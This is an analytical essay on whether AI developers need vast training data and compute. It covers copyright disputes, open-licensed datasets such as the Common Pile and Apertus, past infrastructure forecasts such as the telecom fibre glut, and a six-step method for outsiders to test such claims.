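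OpenAI (2025) brought AGI into the argument in March 2025, in its proposals to the White House science office for a national AI plan. It wrote that American companies were approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030. It therefore called applying fair use to AI "a matter of national security". Fair use is an American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission, depending partly on how far the use transforms the work and whether it harms the work's market. OpenAI said "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American ones lack fair use.

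This is an argument about being first, like the one OpenAI made about electricity. It also equates losing fair use with losing the data, although American companies could still license much of it. OpenAI itself asked for a partial substitute, more access to government-held data, which it said would be particularly important if copyright rules became stricter.

OpenAI told a British consultation that the UK's leadership in AI was "contingent on" a policy that recognised "the crucial role of data". In an earlier submission to the American government, it criticised the British government's plan to let owners opt out, and asked Washington to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms.

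Some people who do not sell AI models also make this argument. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, a submission to the same White House office, law professor Sag (2025) urged the government to be ready to act if courts rejected fair use for training, and gave American leadership as a reason.

### What rights holders answered and what lawmakers did

Seventeen authors, including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin, sued OpenAI in 2023, accusing it of "systematic theft on a mass scale". TechSpot reports that rights holders also argue that models trained on their work may replace them in the market. Managing IP's *Weekly take*, a trade press column, objected that OpenAI seemed to want to use any work whose owner had not opted out.

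American politicians have mostly left the copyright question to the courts. The White House's July 2025 action plan did not mention copyright, although President Trump said at its launch that developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book. In March 2026 the administration said it believed training on copyrighted work was lawful but that judges should decide.

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers use any work unless its owner objected. Musicians and writers campaigned against this, and the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make companies disclose which works they had used. The House of Commons removed that requirement before the law passed in June 2025. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option.

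The European Union's 2019 copyright directive already lets anyone mine publicly available text unless the owner opts out in a machine-readable form. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Small developers can comply. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation of one such summary, shows that a Swiss public project had updated it within three days of releasing its model.

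### Why larger models use up the available text

Hoffmann and colleagues advise increasing parameters and training text in roughly equal proportion, so 100 times the compute calls for about ten times the text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. The Chinese model Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion.

If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs each did 10^15 useful operations a second for three months (illustrative figures), they would do about 8 × 10^26 operations in total. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a frontier training run of that size would use roughly 50 trillion tokens, and one with 100 times as much computation would use roughly 500 trillion.

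Developers may run out of public text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Private messages and documents would add a great deal, but companies can't simply collect them from the web.

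So builders are right that scaling present methods requires more and more text. But the same estimate weakens the case for free access as a lasting solution. If the public stock runs out around 2030 even when developers take all of it, they will soon need another source even if the law gives them free access.

### Can a model do without unlicensed text?

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected 8 terabytes of text that was in the public domain or under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. The text came from 30 kinds of source, including research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, software and more than a million transcribed videos. They left out sources with doubtful licences and text written by language models. The work took two years, according to an announcement, also titled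 *The Common Pile v0.1*, by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led it.

The fairest comparison used small models. The researchers trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections, then averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb (filtered web pages, unlicensed) | 43.7 |
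| OSCAR (lightly filtered web pages, unlicensed) | 40.9 |
| The Common Pile, after filtering | 40.8 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, partly unlicensed) | 39.6 |
| Common Corpus (an earlier openly licensed collection) | 37.6 |

The model trained on open text matched the one trained on ordinary web text but scored lower than the one trained on the best-filtered web text. The gap was largest on a test of everyday situations, where the open-text model scored 39.9 and the best-filtered model scored 48.2. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that open sources contain few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. On tests of scientific and academic knowledge, the open-text model did as well as any other.

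They then trained models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 54.7 across eleven tests, against 53.4 for Meta's first Llama model of the same size and training length. With 2 trillion tokens, Comma averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 at 55.8 and a DeepSeek model at 58.8. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called the idea that "unlicensed text drives performance" "unjustified", according to *EleutherAI releases massive AI training dataset of licensed and open domain text*.

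That goes too far, because the comparison holds the amount of training text constant, and open text is in short supply. After filtering, the Common Pile shrank to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. To reach 2 trillion, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the tests where the first Comma model scored 54.7.

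The supply of open text also depends on unsettled law. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch collection, excludes "share-alike" text, which anyone may reuse if they release the result on the same terms, because a court might decide that those terms apply to a model trained on it. Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange use these licences. Stack Exchange and the wikis run by Wikipedia's parent foundation together made up 22 percent of Comma's main training mix.

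### What a developer loses by respecting refusals

A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of obeying these files. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that had blocked the main AI crawlers by January 2025, which reduced the text by 8 percent. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the full collection, and another on the same number from the filtered one.

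Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8 percent, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5. That lead comes from a single test. On the other nine, the model trained without the sites was 0.3 points behind, so the two were practically equal. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, which made up a further 4 percent of the text, gave an average of 42.6.

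Medicine was an exception. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with and without the blocked medical sites. Including the sites raised the model's score on medical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Models trained without the blocked sites were also worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at resisting deliberately misleading claims.

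The scaling formula would predict a small effect. With 8 percent less text, the part of the error caused by limited training data rises by only about 2 percent, which such noisy tests would hardly detect. Publishers' text also reached the model through copies on other sites. Passages matching New York Times articles appeared in 0.35 percent of documents before the filtering and 0.27 percent afterwards. The experiment shows that a developer can honour refusals with little loss of performance as long as most owners don't refuse and many copies remain. If most owners refused, the loss could be much larger.

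Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied the same rule at a much larger scale. They trained Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. They trained only on permissively licensed code.

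On tests of general language understanding, the basic model averaged 67.5, level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3. The finished assistant did worse in other areas:

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |

Differences in training, as well as the missing data, may explain these gaps. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most rival models had extra reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and programming, and Apertus did not. About 40 percent of Apertus's training text was not in English, and a special training method kept it from memorising passages. OLMo 2, a fully open American model with less than half as many parameters, scored 77.9 on the knowledge test, so part of the gap there must have a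 cause other than a shortage of secret data.

Users of Apertus disagree about how much the restrictions matter. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says that giving up some data affects a model's general capabilities, while Damiano Binaghi of the Swiss company Artificialy calls the resulting quality gap slight. His colleague Federico Magnolfi estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch, and said that closing the gap would take more training, computing capacity and investment.

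Neither Fan and colleagues nor the Apertus team tested whether developers need permission. The Apertus team trained its model mostly on web pages whose owners had neither agreed nor objected. Only the Common Pile was limited to text whose owners had released it for any use.

### How far these tests are from the frontier

All the models in these tests used far less training computation than a frontier model, as estimated with the 6ND rule. The last column compares them with the illustrative Astra run of 8 × 10^26 operations.

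| Test | Longest training run | Operations | Frontier run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^22 | About 50,000 times |
| Kandpal and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | About 9,500 times |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | About 130 times |

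Larger models learn more from rare passages, and Fan and colleagues warn that their models may have been too small to benefit from the removed text. A frontier model might gain more from a medical journal than theirs did.

Newer work has not closed this gap. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced another model trained only on the Common Pile. It was the best open model of its size on its developers' tests, but it has only 1.8 billion parameters. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and colleagues, 2025) collected 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, which is useful for a single language but tiny compared with a frontier training set. For Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, the Swiss team trained the large model on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. That brings the model's total training compute to about 7 × 10^24 operations, still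 less than a hundredth of the illustrative frontier run. One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models".

The formula gives a rough estimate of how a frontier model trained only on open text would compare. Researchers found in 2023 that a model can be trained on the same text about four times with almost no loss of benefit, so the filtered Common Pile, repeated four times, is worth about 1.8 trillion tokens. With that much data instead of 50 trillion tokens, the part of the model's error due to limited data would be about two and a half times as large. This is a long extrapolation, but it supports a narrower version of OpenAI's claim, that a developer using the methods of 2022 and restricted to today's English-language open text would probably build a clearly worse model.

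### Did anyone have to take it without paying?

Even if training a model requires books, its developer may not need to take them for free. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case three authors brought in 2024, the court found that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books from online libraries. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books instead, often second-hand, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

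In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, and so was scanning copies it had bought, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works.

Buying the books would probably have cost much less than the settlement. If buying and scanning each book cost $20, for illustration, 7 million books would cost $140 million. That is less than a tenth of the settlement and about 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's scanning operation shows that piracy wasn't necessary, although it was faster and more convenient.

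The case doesn't show that developers can license everything. A second-hand purchase pays the author nothing, and Anthropic could train on the scans without a licence only because the judge accepted fair use, as OpenAI had asked. Books are also a small part of the supply. If each book contains 130,000 tokens, 7 million books contain about 0.9 trillion tokens, or 2 percent of a 50-trillion-token training set.

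Most of the rest is web pages, which no single seller can license. Even Gienapp and colleagues, who favour openly licensed data, say that asking every owner for consent is infeasible at that scale. This is the builders' best argument against paying, but it rests on the cost of finding and paying millions of people, which a collective licence or a levy could reduce. Large publishers are easier to find, and OpenAI has signed licences with several, including the Associated Press and News Corp.

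Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training text even low wages would cost billions of dollars. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a bill of a few billion would be painful but hardly impossible for it to pay. A university or start-up might well be unable to pay it. Meta won a copyright case in June 2025, largely because the writers suing it had offered little evidence of harm to their market. In that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that if copyrighted works were as necessary as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

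### Does it have to be so much?

Developers already discard most of what they collect. The last stages of Apertus's training used only the best tenth of the web pages in its main languages, as rated by an automatic filter. When the team compared sources in small trials, a collection selected for educational value produced the largest improvement. Better filtering can therefore make up for having less data to some extent, although someone still has to collect the pages before they can be filtered.

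A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, hundreds of thousands of times less than a frontier model might be trained on. So in principle, general intelligence doesn't require trillions of words. But children also have years of sight, touch and conversation, and brains shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how to make a machine learn language as efficiently. The comparison is evidence against the claim that AGI is impossible without the world's text, but it doesn't help a company build a better model next year.

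Synthetic data, which is text written by one model to train another, is a more practical substitute. In 2024, Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, largely on synthetic data, much of it written by GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. In other experiments, where each new model was trained only on output from earlier ones, the models lost the rarer parts of what they had learned and eventually produced nonsense. Keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

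Synthetic text still raises the copyright question, because the model that generates it was usually trained on unlicensed work. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it for this reason. A developer that uses synthetic text may need less new human text, but still depends on text that somebody took earlier without a license.

Developers can reduce the need for human-written text further on tasks that a computer can check. They can give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, let it try many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported doing this with no worked human solutions at that stage, and the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. But the model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so this method also reduced the need for more text without showing that a model could start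 with none. It works best where a program can recognise a correct answer, and no program can mark a history essay or medical advice as reliably as a mathematics problem.

Both substitutes replace data with computation, because a model needs chip time to write each synthetic page and make each failed attempt. A company that loses access to text, or runs out of it, therefore has a stronger reason to ask for data centres. A company that wins free access could get the same performance with somewhat fewer data centres.

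## How did earlier claims of this kind turn out?

Companies and governments have argued before that a new technology would soon need an enormous amount of infrastructure. Some of those claims are now old enough to check, and the best documented is about internet traffic in the late 1990s.

### Internet traffic and the fibre glut

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* said that "traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days", or more than twelvefold a year. Six pages later, it gave the source as an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. The Associated Press attributed the figure to the government.

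Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T at the time, later traced the estimate further back in an email reproduced in Coluccio's *off-topic* (2010). The department had taken it from a white paper by Inktomi, a software company, and Inktomi credited it to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. A press article reposted as *This article is fascinating* dates the white paper to 1997 and quotes O'Dell's forecast that "demand will far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future". UUNET sold network capacity and Inktomi sold software that relieved congestion, so both stood to gain if customers expected a shortage.

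The claim was true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled every three or four months, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*. By October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko had published evidence in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year. UUNET's later statements were mostly about its network's capacity, not its traffic. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

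Builders kept using the old figure anyway. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the American fibre supply could not meet demand within a few years. *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (Deseret News, 2001) reports that companies spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of optical fibre around the world.

Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. Doubling every three months is a 16-fold increase each year, or almost 17 million-fold over six years. American internet backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Odlyzko calculated that, at the claimed rate, they would have carried enough by the end of 2000 to give each of 500 million users 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of those users had modems limited to 28,000 bits a second and used them for less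 than an hour a day.

In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list for network operators what they had believed about the claim at the time. Veterans at the large networks replied that they had been sure by the late 1990s that it was false, because they could see the traffic that UUNET exchanged with them. They had said nothing in public, partly out of loyalty to a colleague and partly because the claim helped them win money and equipment from their own managers. One network company, Genuity, kept quiet because admitting slower growth might have looked like losing market share. When Odlyzko told AT&T's internet managers in 2000 that traffic was only doubling each year, many of them seemed disappointed, although AT&T's own traffic was growing twice as fast.

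The crash followed within months. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, blames two mistakes. Investors assumed an astronomical growth rate for the internet and then applied it to the whole long-distance network, of which the internet was only a tenth. His figures for the end of 1997 make it possible to work out what demand actually did over the next four years:

| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
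|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 percent | 10 percent | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45 percent | 40 percent | 173 |
| Internet | 10 percent | 100 percent | 160 |
| Total | 100 percent | | 399 |

Demand grew about fourfold, while the capacity of installed fibre grew about 500-fold. If traffic had really doubled every 100 days, demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, far exceeding even that capacity. Odlyzko estimated the waste at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003).

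A company could forecast demand correctly and still be hurt by competitors who overestimated it. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, had planned for traffic to double each year. It went bankrupt in 2002, partly because competitors who expected much faster growth had built cables alongside its own.

Critics of the build-out also used a doubtful number. Newspapers reported that only 5 percent of the fibre was in use. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, suggests that people had confused different measurements. The bank Merrill Lynch had estimated that 35 percent of the fibre was "lit", meaning connected to working equipment, and that traffic used an average of 3 percent of the active capacity.

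Fibre makers used the confusion to predict a shortage by the winter of 2002. They took a newer figure for average traffic, 10.7 percent of capacity, assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, and got a peak of 107 percent. Merrill Lynch thought peak traffic was five or six times the average, which gives 54 to 64 percent, below the level at which networks usually add capacity.

### Half of America's electricity

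In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They wrote that the internet already used 8 percent of American electricity and computing as a whole about 13 percent, and that it was reasonable to expect half of the grid to be powering the digital economy within a decade. Part of their evidence was that web traffic was doubling every three months.

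The numbers came from a report by Mills for the Greening Earth Society, a group set up by a coal industry association. Mills and Amory Lovins, an energy researcher, argued about them by email for months (*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, 1999). Lovins called the society a propaganda arm of the coal industry. In reply to earlier questions, Mills said that the society had sponsored one part of the research and that his assumptions were fairly clear. The assumptions were at least published, so other people could test them.

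*Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) corrected Mills's estimate of the internet's electricity use device by device. Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, but measurements suggested about 200. He had assumed the same 1,000 watts for every router, a device that directs traffic between networks, although the vast majority drew 40 or less. Corrections like these reduced his estimate by a factor of about eight. *Electricity used by office equipment and network equipment in the U.S.* separately put the total for that equipment at 74 terawatt-hours a year, or 2 percent of the country's electricity. Adding electronics factories and telecommunications raised the share to 3 percent.

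Koomey and colleagues also worked out what the forecast required. If total electricity use grew as the government expected, computing could reach half of it by 2010 only if computing's own use rose four and a half times and all other use fell by a third. Nobody had suggested that homes and factories would cut their use that much. The forecast also fit poorly with national statistics, which showed electricity use growing more slowly in the late 1990s than in the years before, even though the economy grew faster.

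By then the figures had spread widely. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, looked for the source of the 8 percent figure and found that "all trails led to" Huber and Mills. Koomey and colleagues found five investment bank reports that repeated the numbers with little or no sign that anyone disputed them. They also knew of a generator manufacturer that had considered changing its strategy because of the expected demand.

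The forecast's effect on what was built is harder to determine. Schaal's *Why it happened?* recounts that around 2001 independent power companies planned to add 380,000 megawatts to an American system of 750,000, and many of those plans soon collapsed. Platt's *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries* attributes the boom to better turbines and cheap gas, and the bust to high gas prices, the fall of Enron and the withdrawal of credit. The computer forecast probably encouraged some investors, but it was at most one cause among several.

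Koomey estimates that even in 2024 computing used only about 6 percent of the world's electricity. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the 1999 episode that such forecasts are always wrong. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a study that Nvidia paid for, describes how data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, then hardly grew from 2010 to 2018 as the industry turned to efficiency. Between 2020 and 2023, their share of American electricity use roughly doubled, from about 2 percent to 4.4 percent.

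### Machine intelligence by government programme

Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, promising computers that could reason, converse and translate within about ten years. It planned to build machines with many processors working in parallel to perform up to a billion steps of logical deduction a second. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might take over the computer industry.

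That same year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its three showcase projects were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Its planners expected new chips and parallel machines to allow better vision, speech and reasoning programs, which would in turn make the military systems possible. They used Japan's project as one argument for their own. Britain started its £350 million Alvey programme for much the same reason.

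Japan spent roughly $400 million. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put US spending at about $1 billion. The claims came from official plans with budgets and target dates, so they could be checked against the machines built by those dates. Japan's engineers built parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and came close to the lower end of their speed target. But the machines could not hold a conversation, and ordinary commercial computers were improving so quickly that few people wanted the specialized ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

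DARPA's test vehicle reached 31 kilometres an hour on a road but only about 3 across rough ground. From 1987 the agency cut much of the AI work and moved towards fast computers for general scientific use. Some of the research later proved valuable, particularly in speech recognition and self-driving vehicles. In 2005 a Stanford team's car used six ordinary computers to drive itself 212 kilometres through the Mojave Desert in a DARPA competition.

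A step of logical deduction takes about 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even the top of Japan's target range was at most a trillion instructions a second. A single GPU of the kind assumed earlier for GPT-6 Astra does about a thousand times as many operations. The Japanese planners backed hand-written rules, a method that later researchers largely abandoned, and vastly underestimated the computing power that the successful methods would use. The case therefore doesn't show that hardware can't produce intelligence. A builder can fairly cite the Fifth Generation as a project that was too small, though a sceptic can reply that its planners were just as confident as today's builders about how much computing power they needed.

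### Larger language models

Believers in scale did much better in 2020. That January, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published scaling laws for language models, some of which held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and said they expected larger models to keep improving. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, since its business depended on raising money for computers.

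OpenAI then built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Many researchers doubted that this could continue. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that lower error was not the same as understanding.

OpenAI tested the forecast while GPT-4 was still in training. Its engineers predicted the model's final error from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, and the prediction was accurate. GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus's essay and was much more capable than GPT-3.

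In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI progress. They expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13 percent by the middle of 2022. The actual best score was 50 percent. Google's model achieved this partly through extra mathematical training and by choosing the most common answer from many attempts, so scale was not the only reason for the improvement.

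The believers got important details wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that this wasted a great deal of computation. In November 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from simply enlarging the first stage of training had levelled off, and much of the progress since has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The believers' broad forecast that more compute would help was still far more accurate than the sceptics' forecast that the gains would stop early. But Kaplan and colleagues did not estimate how much compute AGI would require.

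### Does the AI build-out resemble the failures?

OpenAI gained from its scaling laws just as UUNET gained from the traffic claim, so self-interest doesn't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. The two forecasts differed in how easily rivals could check them. OpenAI published its measurements and formula, and competitors who trained their own models found the same general pattern. The traffic claim reached the public through a chain of organisations that trusted one another, and by the time the government repeated it, hardly anybody asked who had made the measurements or what they had measured.

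Compared with those earlier claims, the figures behind the AI build-out are mixed. Anyone will be able to check Anthropic's forecast of a 5 GW training site in 2028 against the outcome, and researchers outside the companies estimate chip sales, power use and training compute. Latitude Media's *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth* also calls the electricity forecasts "tamer than those in 1999", and the Berkeley laboratory's forecast of 11.8 percent for 2030 is far below the half predicted in 1999.

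The resemblance is closer where companies treat capacity as demand. People came to treat UUNET's statements about how fast it was expanding its network as proof that customers needed the network. A developer makes the same mistake when it supports its request for power with a forecast of what the industry will install. The telecom companies also assumed that a brief spurt of growth would continue for years. Anthropic's quarterly growth of 144 percent in the spring of 2026 would have been an equally poor basis for predicting its growth that summer. In both booms, suppliers lent money to their customers. In the late 1990s, the equipment maker Lucent committed billions of dollars to network companies that used the money to buy Lucent's products.

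AI customers pay large sums and rents for chips have risen, so the usual reply to this comparison, that demand for AI is real, is a good one. But demand for the internet was also real. Traffic doubled every year, and the companies still went bankrupt because they had built for even faster growth.

Much of the fibre glut came from new equipment that could send many colours of light down a single fibre, each carrying its own data, which multiplied what each fibre could carry by about a hundred. The amount of fibre itself had grown roughly in line with demand, as carriers laid about five times as much for about four times as much traffic. If better methods similarly multiplied what each AI chip could do, a build-out that looked reasonable when companies ordered it could turn out far too large.

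Evidence from the Swiss academic network suggests caution about the builders' likely reply that cheaper computation creates its own demand. Odlyzko found that the network's traffic from the United States grew by a steady 88 percent a year between 1996 and 2001. When the operators tripled the capacity of a badly congested link, growth sped up only briefly before returning to its usual rate. Users did not fill the extra capacity just because it was there, though university users didn't pay by the byte and may be a poor guide to companies buying AI.

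### What remains after an overbuild

Some defenders of the build-out accept that it may be too large but argue that society will benefit anyway, as it did from the fibre laid during the telecom bubble. At the end of 2001, the ratio of capacity to demand on the long-distance network was about 125 times what it had been four years earlier. If demand doubled every year, the ratio would take about seven years to return to its earlier level. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *Growth of the Internet*, likewise expected supply and demand to be roughly balanced within several years. Fibre lasts that long, and Magorian (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, thinks most of the long-distance fibre from that period should still be usable today.

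Carriers put less of the fibre into service than is usually claimed. Odlyzko's impression is that they never used much of it, because better fibre soon came on the market. Carriers had often buried four pipes and filled only one, and in some cases they later pulled newer fibre through the empty ones.

Similarly, some parts of an AI data centre last longer than others. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, chips and other computing equipment account for about 68 percent of a site's cost, the building for 27 percent and the additional power infrastructure for 5 percent. Forecasters usually assume that AI chips last four or five years. If demand arrived seven years late, most of the chips would be obsolete, but roughly a third of the original investment would still be usable, or about $13 billion for a 1 GW campus costing $41 billion. New power plants and transmission lines would last longer than the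 building.

Chips still work after five years, and scarcity can keep old ones valuable, as it did in early 2026, when rents rose. After an overbuild, chips wouldn't be scarce, and old ones would be expensive to run compared with newer ones that do more work per watt. Universities and small companies might get a few years of very cheap computing. The methods and open models from the boom would also survive, much as DARPA's research on speech and driving did.

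The people who benefit from infrastructure left over after a bust are seldom the ones who paid for it. Creditors and new owners took over the bankrupt networks cheaply, and the original shareholders mostly lost their money. Similarly, an electricity customer still paying for an unused power line would gain little from a university being able to buy cheap chips.

These four cases can't be used to estimate the probability that the AI build-out will fail. They are well known because they went spectacularly wrong or right, while projects that went as planned, such as a cable that filled up on schedule, rarely get written about. Three failures in four would therefore be a meaningless failure rate. Estimating the probability requires records that also include ordinary projects.

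## How can an outsider test such a claim?

Investors, regulators and journalists can't see a developer's internal experiments, but they can check much of a necessity claim with public information. They can do it in six steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it could prove false.
2. Ask what would be lost with half the resource, or with the same amount two years later.
3. Check the amount against physical supply and against revenue.
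4. Compare what the company tells politicians with what it tells investors, who can sue.
5. Find out who pays if the claim is wrong.
6. Record the forecast, and score it when the date arrives.

OpenAI's plan of late 2025 is a good example because it included numbers. In a livestream that October, Altman said OpenAI had committed to developing 30 GW of computing resources for $1.4 trillion (Seetharaman, *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, 2025).

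### Make it a claim that can fail

Altman's statement included an amount and a price, and a post quoted by ITPro spread the cost over eight years, but the statement didn't include a goal that anyone could check. In the same livestream, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal that is narrower than AGI and easier to judge. One testable version of the claim is therefore that OpenAI can't build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 without 30 GW.

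OpenAI's schedule contradicts this version. If the capacity arrives evenly over eight years, only about 9 GW will be running by March 2028. If OpenAI meets its goal on time, it will have done so without the other 21 GW, although it may want them to run many automated researchers at once or to serve customers.

One version of the claim that could be true is that nobody can build such a system by March 2028 with less than 9 GW. It would be disproved if any developer did so. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on a test of whether a system qualifies, such as a set of unpublished research problems that outside scientists choose and mark.

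### Half as much, or two years later

A regulator can ask the company what it would lose with half the capacity. If the company lists products and customers, its need is commercial. If it names a rival, its argument is about who builds artificial general intelligence first. Its argument is technical only if it can name an experiment or a training run that would be impossible with half the capacity.

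For training, the loss is partly predictable. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted implies that halving the compute raises a model's reducible loss by 11 percent, or 13 percent with the corrected exponents. Better methods later make up the difference. If they multiply the efficiency of compute by g every year, a developer with half the compute reaches the same result after a delay of

ln 2 / ln g years.

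*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses an estimate of 2.8 for g, which gives a delay of about eight months. If g is only 1.5, the delay is about 20 months. Either delay could make a company lose its lead and a great deal of revenue, but the company would still reach the same point.

OpenAI has changed its own plans by nearly as much. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, 43 percent more, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Stan warns that the two figures may not cover the same things. In June, Altman listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three big goals (Fortune, 2026). If most of the increase is real, OpenAI was pursuing much the same goal under two very different budgets, and at least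 one of them was not the minimum needed.

### Can the world supply it?

Building 30 GW over eight years means adding 3.75 GW a year. If chips last five years, OpenAI's suppliers would also have to replace those from the first three years within that period, which raises the average to about 5.2 GW a year. That is about a third of the roughly 15 GW of AI chips that manufacturers supplied in 2025, according to the estimate used earlier to check the electricity forecasts. OpenAI's capacity tripled to 1.9 GW in 2025 and would need to grow by 41 percent a year to reach 30 GW in eight years. The plan is therefore physically possible, but it would leave fewer chips for other buyers unless production grew.

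Altman's longer-term hope fails the same check. He said on the livestream that he would eventually like OpenAI to add a gigawatt every week, or 52 GW a year, which is more than three times the world's 2025 supply of AI chips.

#### Counting fans from space

Outsiders can also check whether anyone is building the data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Much of what OpenAI will have running in March 2028 should therefore be visible from above by early 2027.

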